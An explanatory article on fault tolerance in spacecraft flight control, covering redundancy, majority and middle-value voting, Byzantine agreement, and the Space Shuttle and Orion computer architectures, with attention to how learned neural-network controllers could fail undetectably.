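# Redundancy, voting and failsafes for spacecraft controlled by AI

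## What does a spacecraft's control system have to survive?

A fault-tolerant control system keeps a vehicle safe when some of the system's own parts fail. Spacecraft engineers build such systems from redundancy (several computers doing the same job), voting (a rule for choosing one command when the computers disagree) and failsafes (simpler programs or physical devices that limit the harm when the main system fails). Crewed spacecraft have used these methods for decades with control programs that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller, usually a neural network, instead gets its behaviour from training on examples or in simulation, and nobody has written down the rules it follows. Whether these methods still protect a crew when a learned controller flies the spacecraft depends largely on which faults engineers designed them to catch.

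### The control loop

NASA's textbook chapter *Space Vehicle Control Systems* starts with the heating of a house. With a fireplace, the room ends up at whatever temperature the logs produce, which engineers call open-loop control. A thermostat makes the control closed-loop. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the room's temperature, the thermostat (the controller) compares it with the temperature set on the dial, and the furnace (the actuator) supplies heat until the two agree. If somebody opens a window, the next reading shows the drop and the furnace comes on again.

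A spacecraft needs several kinds of sensor because no single instrument measures everything its control system needs to know. On Orion, the capsule that carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, gyroscopes measure rotation, accelerometers measure changes of speed, and star trackers photograph the sky and match it against a catalogue to find which way the capsule points, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*. A program called a state estimator combines the readings into a best guess of position, velocity, attitude (which way the craft points) and rate of turn. The controller compares that guess with the path the craft should be on and computes a command. Thrusters (small rocket engines) then push the craft, or reaction wheels turn it. The University of Maryland's *Guidance, Navigation, and Control* compares these wheels to very thick CDs and explains that when a motor spins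 one faster in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. The sensors measure the result and the loop repeats, typically several times a second in the small satellites described by the University Nanosat Program (2023), an American scheme in which students build them.

A mistake in this loop has worse consequences than a mistake in a thermostat, because almost nothing in space slows a moving object down. A thruster that pushes off-centre applies a torque T, which gives a craft with moment of inertia I an angular acceleration α, where T = Iα. If the thruster sticks open, the craft spins faster and faster for as long as the propellant flows. Closing the valve removes the torque, but the craft keeps spinning until something pushes the other way. Similarly, a craft moving in a straight line keeps its speed after its engine shuts off.

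### Why the spacecraft cannot wait for Earth

People on the ground could in principle watch the control loop and correct it, and for much of a flight they do, but distance is the most obvious obstacle. A radio signal takes roughly four to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a question and its answer can take nearly 50 minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. When the Perseverance rover landed there in February 2021, the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground lasted about seven minutes and the signal home took more than 11. *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, explains that the rover was already on the surface by the time the team heard that the descent had begun.

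Near the Moon the delay falls to little more than a second, but the link can disappear. Orion passed behind the Moon on 6 April 2026, and the lunar surface blocked its radio signals for about 40 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*. Four days later the capsule entered the atmosphere at 35 times the speed of sound and began a guided descent. The heating surrounded it with plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio, and NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026) gives the expected blackout as about six minutes. Orion flew through both blackouts on conventional software, so the flight provides no evidence about how learned controllers would perform.

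Some failures cause harm too quickly for the ground to respond, even over a perfect communications link. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a NASA guide to designing flight computers and their data networks, calls the interval between a failure and the harm it does the "time to effect". In one example, a spacecraft's attitude control malfunctions during docking. The worst case is a collision that kills the crew, and the time to effect is under one minute, so the response has to be on board already. According to the guide, NASA's rules for crewed vehicles therefore require that a function be able to run without outside help if its loss could be catastrophic. They also require that the crew or the ground be able to monitor and control the system wherever that is necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

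### Four ways to be wrong

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Hodson and colleagues define a fault as the root cause, such as a damaged circuit; an error as the resulting wrong internal state, such as a flipped bit in memory; and a failure as the point at which the part no longer delivers its specified service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists the three in the same order. However, one entry in NASA's safety glossary (2018), taken from a software standard, reverses the first two and defines a fault as the manifestation of an error.

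Random hardware faults are the most familiar kind. A charged particle flips a bit, or a component wears out. The damage may be permanent, or a restart may clear it. Redundancy helps because such a fault usually affects only one computer, provided that the computers do not share a power supply or some other part. Hodson and colleagues treat radiation upsets as a normal condition of flight, so a craft that must survive one broken component must also survive a subsequent upset.

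A design error is different because it is present in every copy of a program from release. It has no effect until certain conditions trigger it, and then all the copies fail together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail from one cause. Besides shared software, Hodson and colleagues list shared compilers, manufacturing methods and physical space as possible causes. NASA requires crewed systems to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, but warns in a note to the rule that redundancy alone does not meet the rule's intent, since identical units can be ineffective in unanticipated conditions.

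A control system also has to survive wrong inputs, which can cause failures even when the computers and their programs are working correctly. Hodson and colleagues describe a lander whose laser altimeter reports a false height, perhaps because of worn or badly fitted optics. An interface unit combines the height with other sensor readings and sends the packet to all three flight computers, which could then agree on the same wrong action. According to the guide, acting on the data would result in loss of control of the vehicle and possibly the death of the crew. The lander in the example carries three altimeters for this reason. A reading that is wrong by a believable amount is much more dangerous than a missing reading or one with a bad checksum, which the computers can recognise and ignore.

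Learned controllers add a fourth possibility, that a command is wrong even though nothing has broken, the sensors are accurate, and the program runs as built. A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs suit the training cases. The formula yields an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in training. For example, a network that steers by camera towards a space station might have trained only on pictures of the station in ordinary light. If a low sun behind a newly attached module then throws glare across the docking port, the network could give the wrong thruster command, even though the camera records the scene accurately and the command's size, format and timing are all normal. Many networks also output a confidence score, but that score comes from the same trained numbers and can be high even in cases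 like this.

One could class this as a design error, since every copy of the network shares the weakness and better training might have removed it. But it is harder for engineers to deal with beforehand. In a conventional program, they can compare the code with a specification and correct the faulty line. With the glare, there may be no faulty line, and no specification that gives the right command for each possible picture. Nor can engineers easily list the situations in which the network will go wrong, because the ones that matter are those that nobody thought to include. In the terms of Hodson and colleagues, the command is "undetectably incorrect", the same class as the false altitude, but no worn part caused it, so inspecting the hardware would not explain it.

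### Continuing, stopping and falling silent

Three terms describe what a system does after a failure. A fail-operational system continues its full task. NASA's glossary has no entry for this term, but one of its definitions of failure tolerance, the ability to sustain a certain number of failures and still retain capability, comes close. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state and may give up its task to do so. The glossary defines fail-safe as the ability to sustain a failure and still "safely terminate or control the operation". A fail-silent part sends nothing rather than something wrong. The *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) from HPI, a German computer-science institute, describes this as a failure in which "incorrect results are not delivered".

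Engineers mostly design individual parts, not the whole system, to go silent when they fail, and they combine those parts so that the system keeps working. Orion has four flight computer modules, each with internal duplication that continually checks whether its results match. If they differ, because of a hardware fault or a radiation upset, the module stops all its outputs, resets, gets the current situation from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds according to NASA. The capsule can tolerate that gap because the remaining modules keep flying it. Hodson and colleagues describe a drawback of any pair of computers that check each other. The output is more likely to be right, but the pair more often produces no output, since a problem in either computer silences both.

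Comparing the two halves detects a fault in one of them, but it misses an identical error in both. If both run the network misled by glare, they compute the same wrong command, the outputs match, and the system sends the command.

Which of these behaviours a spacecraft needs depends on what it is doing. A Mars rover that no longer knows where it is can stop its wheels and wait for instructions. A capsule coasting far from a station can often shut down its thrusters too, if flight planners have chosen an approach on which an unpowered craft drifts past the station rather than into it. The crew then has time to find the fault, as long as power and air last. A capsule falling through the atmosphere cannot pause its descent, so it must keep steering and holding its heat shield forward.

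A landing burn is even harsher, because the vehicle fires its engine close to the ground to remove the last of its speed, and only the engine prevents a crash. A protective circuit that shuts the engine down at the first sign of disagreement between computers would destroy the vehicle, even if the disagreement was trivial. During those seconds the control system has to be fail-operational, whereas fail-safe was enough for the coasting capsule. An opinion article in Eurasia Review makes the same argument about rovers and returning capsules. It concludes that a safe state depends on the mission and cannot be one universal command, which the physics supports.

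### A docking to think with

Docking contains both situations in a single manoeuvre, and it makes a good test case for the arrangements that engineers have proposed. Picture a crew capsule closing on a station in orbit around the Earth. The capsule is imaginary, and it has these parts:

- Three learned controllers, each on its own computer with its own camera, laser rangefinder and motion sensors. Each of these complete paths, from sensors through a computer to a command, is a channel. The three networks may be copies of one another or may come from separate training.
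- A voter, which compares the three commands and passes one of them on to the thrusters. Its rule could be as simple as a majority.
- One conventional backup controller, a much shorter program that engineers wrote and checked in advance. It cannot dock. It can brake the capsule, back it away from the station and hold it steady.
- Hardware cut-offs on the thrusters: electrical circuits, separate from all the computers, that can remove power from the valves. The valves spring shut without power, whatever command the software is sending.
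- A crew with a hand controller and a switch for the cut-offs, and a control room on Earth that has a radio link most of the time.

Far from the station, the cut-offs work even if all three networks are wrong in the same way. They close the valves, and the capsule coasts past the station on its planned path. In the last few metres, closing the valves still ends any harmful thrust, which may be essential if a thruster has stuck open, but the capsule keeps its spin and its speed towards the station, which is straight ahead. At some point in the approach, closing the valves is therefore no longer enough, and another controller has to be ready to brake with the thrusters. It has to take over soon enough for the braking to work, within the minute or less that Hodson and colleagues give for a malfunction at this stage.

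## How does voting stop a faulty computer, and what breaks a tie?

Suppose the voter in the imaginary capsule follows a two-out-of-three rule and sends the thrusters whatever command at least two channels agree on. The thrusters then get the right command even if a single faulty channel sends the wrong one or none at all. Engineers write such rules as M-out-of-N, meaning the system takes an action when at least M of its N channels call for it.

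### Two out of three

Suppose that each channel has a probability p of failing during the docking, and that one channel's failure makes another's no more likely. The vote fails if at least two channels fail. Any of three pairs could fail while the remaining channel works, so the probability of exactly two failures is 3p²(1 − p). The probability of three failures is p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

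If p = 0.01, this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. A single channel would fail in one docking out of 100, and the three voting together in roughly one out of 3,400.

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) derives the same result for computers in space and military systems, and notes that voting helps reliable computers most. At p = 0.5, three channels are no better than one, and below that they are worse, because a majority of them has probably failed. This can happen on a long flight without repairs. A computer with a constant failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of still working after a period equal to its mean time to failure, whereas three such computers with a vote have only a 31 per cent chance. The paper proposes dividing the computer into small modules, triplicating each one and voting after every module. With 60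 modules and perfect voters, the chance of surviving the same period rises to 95 per cent.

Real voters also fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered 0.001 a reasonable failure probability for one module's voting circuit over about a hundred hours. A single voter with that failure probability would raise the capsule's total failure probability from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and the voter would cause most of the failures. Their design therefore triplicates the voters too, so that a broken voter spoils only one of the three copies of the next module. The assumption that the channels fail independently is harder to satisfy, because all three can share a flaw, which the formula leaves out.

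### Kinds of voter

An exact-match voter compares the channels' outputs bit by bit and passes on the majority value. Designers don't have to decide how large a difference matters, because any difference may indicate a failure. The Space Shuttle's computers worked on this principle. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how each computer added up its critical commands and compared the sum with the sums from the others.

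Other voters accept outputs that are close but not identical. The simplest treats two values as agreeing if they differ by less than some tolerance. The tolerance is hard to choose, because the voter rejects good channels if it is too tight and accepts bad ones if it is too loose. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* describes how engineers set the limit for a single sensor at three standard deviations from normal. For the difference between two sensors, they used √2 times as much, because both sensors contribute errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a good sensor still exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 readings. At five readings a second, that would cause a false alarm about every 75 seconds if the voter acted on single readings. Waiting for several bad readings in a row makes false alarms rarer but gives a faulty sensor longer to do harm.

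A middle-value voter needs no tolerance. It sorts the three values and takes the middle one. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, explains why this is safe with one faulty channel. If the faulty value is the highest or lowest, the middle value comes from a working channel. If the faulty value is in the middle, it lies between two good values and is therefore acceptable. Suppose the three channels call for thruster firings of 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 seconds. The middle value is 1.1 seconds, while the average is 3.7, because one wild value distorts an average much more. Averaging voters therefore often discard the extremes first. With only two channels left, there is no middle value. The Shuttle's designers initially planned to average the two in that case, which only halves a faulty channel's error.

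Voting can also take place at the actuator, which Butler calls mechanical voting. Each channel drives its own share of the mechanism, the forces add up, and the working channels overpower the faulty one. The movement may differ slightly from what the computers commanded, but the control loop measures the result and corrects it. Sklaroff describes such an actuator for the Shuttle's aerodynamic surfaces, with four channels pushing on one mechanism. It could bypass a channel that pushed against the others for too long. This arrangement removes the single voter between the computers and the hardware, although the mechanism that adds the forces still has to work.

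All these voters compare the channels only with one another, so they can choose wrongly when a failure is hard to detect. In orbit the Shuttle turned very slowly, so a gyroscope stuck at zero looked much like a working one. According to NASA, if two gyroscopes stuck this way undetected, the system could later reject two working ones. The first fix prevented this but made the system switch between sensors so often that the thrusters used significantly more fuel.

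### The same inputs at the same time

Exact matching works only if all the non-faulty computers produce the same output, which requires them to start from the same input. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of two processors that read a clock just as it advances. One gets the old time and the other the new time, though nothing is broken.

The capsule has the same difficulty with its rangefinders. Suppose it is closing on the station at 10 centimetres a second and one computer takes its reading a tenth of a second after another. The second range is a centimetre shorter. Both readings are right, and each computer calculates the right command for its reading, but the commands differ in their last few bits. If all three computers take their readings at different moments, an exact-match voter may receive three different commands.

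A tolerance would cover a small difference in thrust, but it would not help when the program has to choose between two actions. If the rule is to start braking at 20 metres, a computer with a reading of 19.99 metres brakes and one with a reading of 20.01 metres does not. The state estimator can also carry a small difference from one step to the next, so that the computers gradually diverge. Sklaroff reports that this does happen when computers work from different data.

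Designers therefore have the computers share their readings before calculating anything, and they synchronise the computers so that each step begins from the same data. Sklaroff explains that one synchronisation point per cycle is enough if every task runs in a fixed cycle. If urgent tasks can interrupt others, the computers have to synchronise wherever one task uses another's results. Their clocks also need repeated correction, because no two clocks run at exactly the same rate.

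A middle-value voter avoids much of this work, and it suits separately trained controllers because their commands will differ slightly even on identical inputs. But designers often add a rule that blocks any input too far from the last middle value, and NASA's *Test Stories* shows how several voters with this rule can come to disagree. The highest and lowest of three signals may both be almost far enough from the middle one to be blocked. One voter samples the middle signal when it is slightly high and blocks the lowest. Another samples it a moment later, when it is slightly low, and blocks the highest. The two voters are then using different inputs, so their outputs can start to differ as the signals change.

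### When two channels disagree

A system with three channels can tie after one fails and the voter excludes it. If the two remaining channels send different commands, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. Four channels can also split two against two. In an actuator that adds forces, the last two channels in a tie push against each other until somebody resets one of them, which Sklaroff calls a "standoff".

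One way to break the tie is to have both computers test themselves. The coverage, c, is the probability that the tests identify a failure when there is one. The probability that one of the two computers fails is about 2p, and the pair is lost if the tests miss the failure, so the probability of losing the pair is roughly 2p(1 − c). That is smaller than p only if c is greater than 0.5. Two computers with poor self-tests are therefore worse than one, and Sklaroff obtains the same result from a fuller model. In his figures for the Shuttle's central processor, built-in circuits alone gave a coverage of only 36.9 per cent. Adding a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm if the program stops resetting it, brought this to 68.5 per cent, and adding a short test program brought it to 88.7 per cent. A longer program reached 96.8 per cent but took too much memory and time to run in flight. With p = 0.01,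 a coverage of 88.7 per cent gives a failure probability of about 0.0023, which is lower than that of one computer but nearly eight times that of three computers with a vote.

Self-tests also look only for broken hardware, so they would miss a bad command caused by glare.

In a self-checking pair, like those inside Orion's flight computer modules, both computers go silent when their results differ and a second pair takes over, so the system doesn't need to identify which computer is wrong. With p = 0.01, the probability that each of the two pairs loses at least one computer is about 0.0004. This is slightly worse than the 0.0003 for a vote among three computers, and it requires a fourth. However, a double failure usually causes silence, which the capsule's backup controller can detect easily, whereas two failed channels out of three may outvote the good one and send a wrong command.

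A fixed priority order takes fewer resources. The spacecraft follows computer A's commands and keeps computer B in reserve. The American space station Skylab had a pair like this, and switching over took up to 2.75 seconds, according to Sklaroff. In that time, a capsule approaching at 10 centimetres a second would move about 28 centimetres closer to the station. The order always produces a decision, but the decision is wrong when A is faulty, so the spacecraft needs another way to detect A's failure, such as the self-tests Skylab used.

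Past reliability can break a tie in place of a fixed order. NASA describes a computer with two memories that switches away from one when it makes an error, then stays with the other until that one makes an error. This keeps the computer from returning too soon to a memory that may still be faulty. A good record is weaker evidence for a controller whose circumstances change, because a network could steer perfectly through hours of open space and then fail when it first encounters the station's new module.

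Checking the channels against physics provides evidence that does not depend on either channel's record. If the last agreed range was 20 metres and the capsule is closing at 10 centimetres a second, the range a second later should be about 19.9 metres. A channel that reports 14 metres must be wrong, because no thruster could have moved the capsule that far in a second. The same kind of check can reject a command that would speed the capsule up in the last few metres, so it can catch some bad commands from a learned controller, which a self-test cannot do. It can miss errors small enough to be plausible, such as a range that drifts by a few millimetres in each step.

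A third system or a person that works differently from the two channels could also break the tie. The capsule's backup controller cannot dock, so it cannot determine which of two fine adjustments is better, but it can calculate which leaves enough room to brake. An astronaut at the window may see at once which channel is wrong. However, people need time to notice and understand a problem, and in the last metres there may be less than a minute.

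If none of these methods breaks the tie, the system needs a default action, such as coasting past the station or, when close to it, braking. The designers have to choose a default for each stage of the flight beforehand, and the computers have to agree on which stage the spacecraft is in.

### Byzantine faults

All of this assumes that a faulty unit sends the same wrong value to every other unit. In a Byzantine fault, the faulty unit sends different values to different units. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues, who imagined the generals of a Byzantine army camped around a city. The generals could communicate only by messenger, and some of them were traitors who sent conflicting orders.

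Lamport, in *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, traces the practical problem to the oil embargo of the 1970s, when engineers considered saving fuel with aerodynamically unstable aircraft that only a computer could fly. He explains that if the computer stopped for 20 milliseconds, the wings would fall off.

A weak electrical signal can make working computers disagree, because one receiver may read it as a 1 and another as a 0, even if both are on the same wire. This happened to a Space Shuttle during fuelling on 13 May 2008. One of its four computers disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting, the remaining two disagreed with each other as well. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, all four computers were working. A diode, a component that lets current through in one direction, had cracked in a unit that passed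 data to them, which weakened some of the bits in its signal. The least sensitive receiver missed those bits first, and the others missed them as the crack widened. NASA adds that four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but that the software for handling such faults was badly designed.

Timing errors can have the same effect. NASA's account also describes laboratory tests of a data network for cars and aircraft, in which radiation upset one chip's clock settings so that it transmitted slightly too early or too late. When a message came early, chips with fast clocks accepted it and chips with slow clocks rejected it, and the network split into two groups that could not communicate.

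Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty computer, as Lamport recalls in a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. In that paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that three are not enough if the fault is Byzantine. They asked how computers can exchange readings so that all the working ones end up with the same value for each computer, and so that the value for each working computer is the one it sent.

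The argument in the later paper uses generals who must attack or retreat, but it applies equally well to three computers. Suppose computer C sends an instruction, "brake" or "coast", to computers A and B, which then relay what they received to each other.

Suppose C is working and B is faulty. C sends "brake" to A and B, but B relays "coast" to A. A now has "brake" from C and "coast" from B. It must choose "brake", because the second condition requires A to use C's value when C is working.

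Now suppose C is faulty and B is working. C sends "brake" to A and "coast" to B, and B correctly relays "coast" to A. A has the same two messages as before, so it has to choose "brake" again. By the same reasoning, B, which has "coast" from C and "brake" from A, has to choose "coast", so the two working computers choose opposite instructions.

A and B cannot safely fall back on a default whenever their messages conflict, because when C is working, a faulty B could make A ignore a good instruction. Pease and colleagues proved that three computers fail however many rounds of messages they exchange. Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement, so allowing a tolerance does not solve the problem.

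A fourth computer solves this problem. D sends the instruction to A, B and C, and each relays what it received to the other two. If D is working and C is faulty, A receives "brake" from both D and B and something arbitrary from C. The majority is "brake", and B reaches the same result. If D is faulty, it may send "brake" to A and C but "coast" to B. A, B and C are then all working and relay correctly, so each has two "brakes" and one "coast", and all three choose "brake". If D sends three different instructions instead, there is no majority, and all three record the same default.

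Distributing one value this way takes nine messages, three from the sender and two from each receiver. If all four computers each share a reading, they send 36 messages per cycle.

In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 computers, so tolerating two faults takes seven. The number of rounds of messages also grows, to f + 1. Lamport and colleagues prove the minimum number of computers from the case of three, which cannot tolerate one fault. If a method could tolerate f faults with 3f computers or fewer, one could divide those computers into three groups of at most f and have each of three computers simulate one group. A fault in one of the three would then make at most f simulated computers faulty, and the method would still work. Three computers would therefore tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

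The rule holds for unsigned messages, which a faulty computer can alter when it relays them. Pease and colleagues also considered messages signed with an authenticator, a code that only the original sender can produce and any receiver can check. If C sends a signed "brake" to A and a signed "coast" to B, A and B can show each other the conflicting messages and both use the default. Agreement is then possible with any number of computers. A majority vote on their outputs still needs 2f + 1 computers, so that the working ones outnumber the f faulty ones.

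The imaginary capsule's three main computers therefore cannot safely share readings among themselves by unsigned messages. The backup controller's computer could be the fourth participant, since it would only have to relay and count values, not run a network. It would need its own power supply and its own link to each of the others, or one fault could affect two participants at once. Even then, the computers could all agree on a false reading, as in the lander altimeter example, so the capsule still has to compare its rangefinders with one another.

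## How do crewed spacecraft arrange their computers and backups?

The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, combined many of these methods. During launch and landing, four computers ran the same program and voted, while a fifth ran a separately written program that the crew could switch to. Orion also has four main computers and a fifth that differs from them, but it doesn't use a majority vote. The cargo version of SpaceX's Dragon had three main computer units, built from ordinary parts, and lost one on a flight in 2012.

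### Why the Shuttle had four voting computers

Earlier American capsules parachuted into the ocean, so a crude backup was enough to bring a crew home. The Shuttle had to glide without power to a runway. It was also too unstable in the air for a pilot to fly, even briefly, without a computer constantly correcting its motion. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of the Shuttle's electronics, explains that the designers therefore ruled out a backup with reduced performance. NASA instead required the Shuttle to continue its full mission after any single failure and to reach a runway after any two.

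A wrong command that drove one of the Shuttle's control actuators to its limit could destroy the vehicle in 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight. *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (Cox, 2007) reports that the flight-control software ran 25 times a second, or once every 40 milliseconds. In the worst phase, a single bad command could therefore destroy the vehicle before the software ran again. No astronaut can react that fast, so the response had to be automatic.

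The designers considered two simpler arrangements before settling on four synchronised computers. In the first, one computer would command all the actuators, and a separate device would signal the need to switch to a standby computer if the forces on the structure became dangerous. The designers rejected this partly because the signs of danger differed between phases of flight, which could also be a problem for a simple monitor of a learned controller. In the second, the computers would run almost independently, each with its own sensors, and the actuators would smooth out the differences between their commands. This required knowing exactly how the vehicle would fly, but its design was still changing.

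NASA originally planned to tolerate one more failure, which would have required five voting computers, but relaxed the rule to save money and time. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) attributes the choice of four to studies of computer-flown aircraft, which projected that computer failures would cause three losses per million flights with three computers and four per billion with four. A flaw in the program they shared could still make all the computers fail, whether there were three or four.

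### What the computers compared, and how often

Each of the four computers requested data from different sensors, but all four received every reply, so they worked from identical inputs. Whenever a computer finished reading an input, sent an output or moved to another part of the program, it sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. If a computer sent the wrong code or sent it too late, the others ignored it from then on.

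Matching codes showed only that the computers had reached the same point in the program. To check their results, the computers also compared the sums of their commands every 160 milliseconds. According to Tomayko, three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed. Sklaroff, who described the design five years before the first flight, puts the number at two, so NASA may have changed it during development.

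Three mismatches take 320 to 480 milliseconds to appear, depending on when the failure occurs between comparisons, and a wrong command could destroy the vehicle in that time. The force-adding actuators described earlier gave immediate protection, because the three correct channels overpowered the wrong one. Sklaroff points out that a faulty computer could therefore keep sending wrong commands indefinitely without affecting the flight, which gave the computers time to identify the faulty one. The comparison used less than 0.2 per cent of each processor's capacity.

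### After a first and a second failure

When a computer's results differed from the rest, each of the others voted against it. Separate circuits counted the votes, so the system did not rely on a faulty computer to detect its own fault. Two votes were enough to light a warning on the crew's panel, and the crew then had to cut that computer's power by hand. NASA chose not to automate this step because a software error common to all the computers might then have shut them all down.

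After the first failure, the mission could continue with three computers voting. If a second computer failed, the two good ones could still outvote and identify it, and the Shuttle could return to a runway. The two remaining computers could not form a majority if they disagreed, so identifying a third failure depended on the self-tests described earlier.

In the first of NASA's landing trials, a Boeing 747 carried the prototype *Enterprise* into the air and released it. One of *Enterprise*'s computers failed just as the two aircraft separated, but *Enterprise* still landed successfully. Tomayko writes that this did a lot to convince the astronauts that the arrangement worked.

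In orbit, where a short loss of control did less harm, the crew gave the computers different jobs. Tomayko describes a typical arrangement in which two computers handled guidance and a third ran life support, power and the payload. The crew loaded the landing program into a fourth computer, then switched that computer off, ready for an emergency descent. Rearranging the computers took several minutes of manual work, and the crew had to undo the changes before landing.

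Quiet periods in orbit were also the best time to restart a failed computer, since many failures are temporary. Sklaroff calculated that if temporary failures were twice as common as permanent ones, never restarting a computer would lead to 16 times as many losses of the whole set as restarting one after every temporary failure. Restarting only during quiet periods in orbit would lead to 1.6 times as many, and it avoided a complicated procedure during launch or landing.

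### The fifth computer

NASA did not originally plan a backup for the Space Shuttle's four main computers. A panel reviewing preparations for the landing trials later concluded that flying without one was an unnecessary risk, according to Chevers in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. The panel was concerned about the complexity of the synchronisation scheme and the lack of direct manual control. Apollo astronauts could bypass all the electronics and fire the thrusters directly, but a Shuttle pilot's commands always went through the computers.

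The first backup program was very simple, with a flight-control part that took about 6,000 words of computer memory. Its original task was to hold the vehicle steady long enough for the crew to bail out, and NASA intended to remove it after the landing trials. For flights to orbit, however, the backup had to handle the ascent and the whole descent, and it grew to almost 100,000 words.

Humphrey and Price explain in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* why NASA kept the Space Shuttle's backup flight software. The main program had more than 400,000 words of code, and testing every combination of its branches would have taken over 10,000 years on the fastest computers of the time. A second complete version from a separate team would have cost too much, so NASA paid for a reduced one. By the end of the test flights, reported errors in the main program were falling only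 gradually, and NASA expected to keep changing the program for years.

The engineers tried to stop faults from spreading between the main computers and the backup. The backup received the sensor data that the main computers requested and a small amount of data about what they were doing, but sent them no data. It voted on the copies it received from the four computers and checked that the result was plausible. If requests for data appeared on a line at unexpected times, the backup ignored that line.

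Only the crew could engage the backup, by pressing a button on either pilot's hand controller. In 1971, a NASA contractor had proposed a backup that would take over automatically, but NASA later abandoned the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too early. The button took control from all four main computers, and the crew could not switch back. They also had to decide quickly, because the backup depended on the main computers to fetch its data and could stay ready for only a short time after they failed (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*).

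A manual switch was therefore of little use against the fastest failures. If all four computers had sent the same full-deflection command, the actuators would have carried it out, and the vehicle could have broken up before an astronaut noticed the problem and switched to the backup.

When Chevers wrote his account, which NASA published in 1985, no crew had needed the backup in flight. NASA had also dropped a plan to test it in orbit, partly because the flight schedule was full. Confidence in the backup therefore rested mostly on ground tests, which cannot cover every situation. In one ground test, the main and backup programs gave closely matching results, and both were wrong. Different organisations had written the two programs, but they had worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language, compiler and type of computer.

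### The fault that delayed the first launch

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's scheduled first flight, the astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup, but it would not synchronise with the main computers. Garman, deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, traces the fault to the main program. The engineers had suspected the backup because the main computers had been running for almost 30 hours without any apparent problem.

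The fault arose when technicians switched on the first of the main computers. Its program needed the current time to set a start time for its repeating tasks that would keep them in step with the vehicle's telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. Because the computers' clocks differed slightly, the program normally used the first entry in a queue of scheduled tasks, which was identical in every computer and only slightly in the future. The queue should have been empty in the first computer to start, and when it was empty, the program read the computer's clock instead.

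About two years before the flight, programmers had added a routine that ran before this calculation. A short delay in the routine put an entry into the queue. The entry was close enough to the current time to make no difference, so nobody noticed. A year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to prevent an overload elsewhere in the software. From then on, each time the first computer started, there was a one-in-67 chance that the entry would be too far ahead. The start time would then appear to have already passed, and the operating system would postpone it by one cycle.

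During the countdown, nearly all the tasks on the main computers ran one cycle late. A few tasks, including the one that checked for commands from the ground, started independently of the calculation and ran on time. The backup took its timing from the late tasks, so when the on-time tasks requested data, their requests reached it one cycle earlier than it expected. It treated the requests as noise and, under its rule for unexpected data, ignored two of the four groups of lines that carried critical flight data.

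NASA's *40 Years Ago* records that mission managers called off that day's launch and that the team prepared to try again two days later. Restarting the computers cleared the fault, and the Shuttle lifted off on 12 April. The engineers worked out the full explanation about eight hours after that.

The four main computers agreed throughout, so comparing them could not have revealed the error. The backup revealed it because it used its own timing assumptions. But without the backup, the error would have done little harm, and Chevers reports that later analysis showed the mission could have flown successfully despite the error. Garman adds that people in the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable, because it complicated the main program and people might have relied on it too much. Tomayko quotes him as saying that NASA "probably did more damage to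 the system as a whole" by adding it.

### Orion's priority list

Orion carries its four flight computer modules, the self-checking pairs described earlier, in two units. According to an article by Logan Kugler excerpted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, the spacecraft uses the commands of the highest-priority module that has not gone silent, rather than looking for a majority among the four.

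The list works as long as faulty modules reliably go silent. It has an advantage over voting when several modules fail, because Orion can fly on its last module while the two processors inside still check each other. A Shuttle with only one main computer left would have had only that computer's self-tests to detect faults.

NASA gives 22 seconds as the time a silent module takes to rejoin the others. TechRadar's *'We can lose three [computers] and still ride through'* quotes Nate Uitenbroek, who leads software integration for Orion, as saying that the spacecraft can lose three modules in 22 seconds and continue safely on the last. He is describing how many failures the spacecraft can tolerate in quick succession, not how long a module takes to recover. The two claims may be related, since three modules that fail within 22 seconds could all be restarting at once, but one does not prove the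 other.

The automatic restart is a change from the Shuttle, whose designers left restarting to the crew during quiet periods. It suits Orion, which travels through the Van Allen belts, two zones of intense radiation around the Earth. According to NASA, four modules allow Orion to keep flying and firing its thrusters there even if radiation upsets some of the modules.

All eight processors run the same software, so a bug could cause the same error in all of them. Orion therefore has a backup program on a separate computer that also processes images from the spacecraft's cameras. *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* explains that the backup uses different hardware, a different operating system and a different compiler from the main system, and shares no software libraries with it. The Shuttle's two programs had much more in common. Orion's backup is also simpler than the main software and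 runs continuously in the background.

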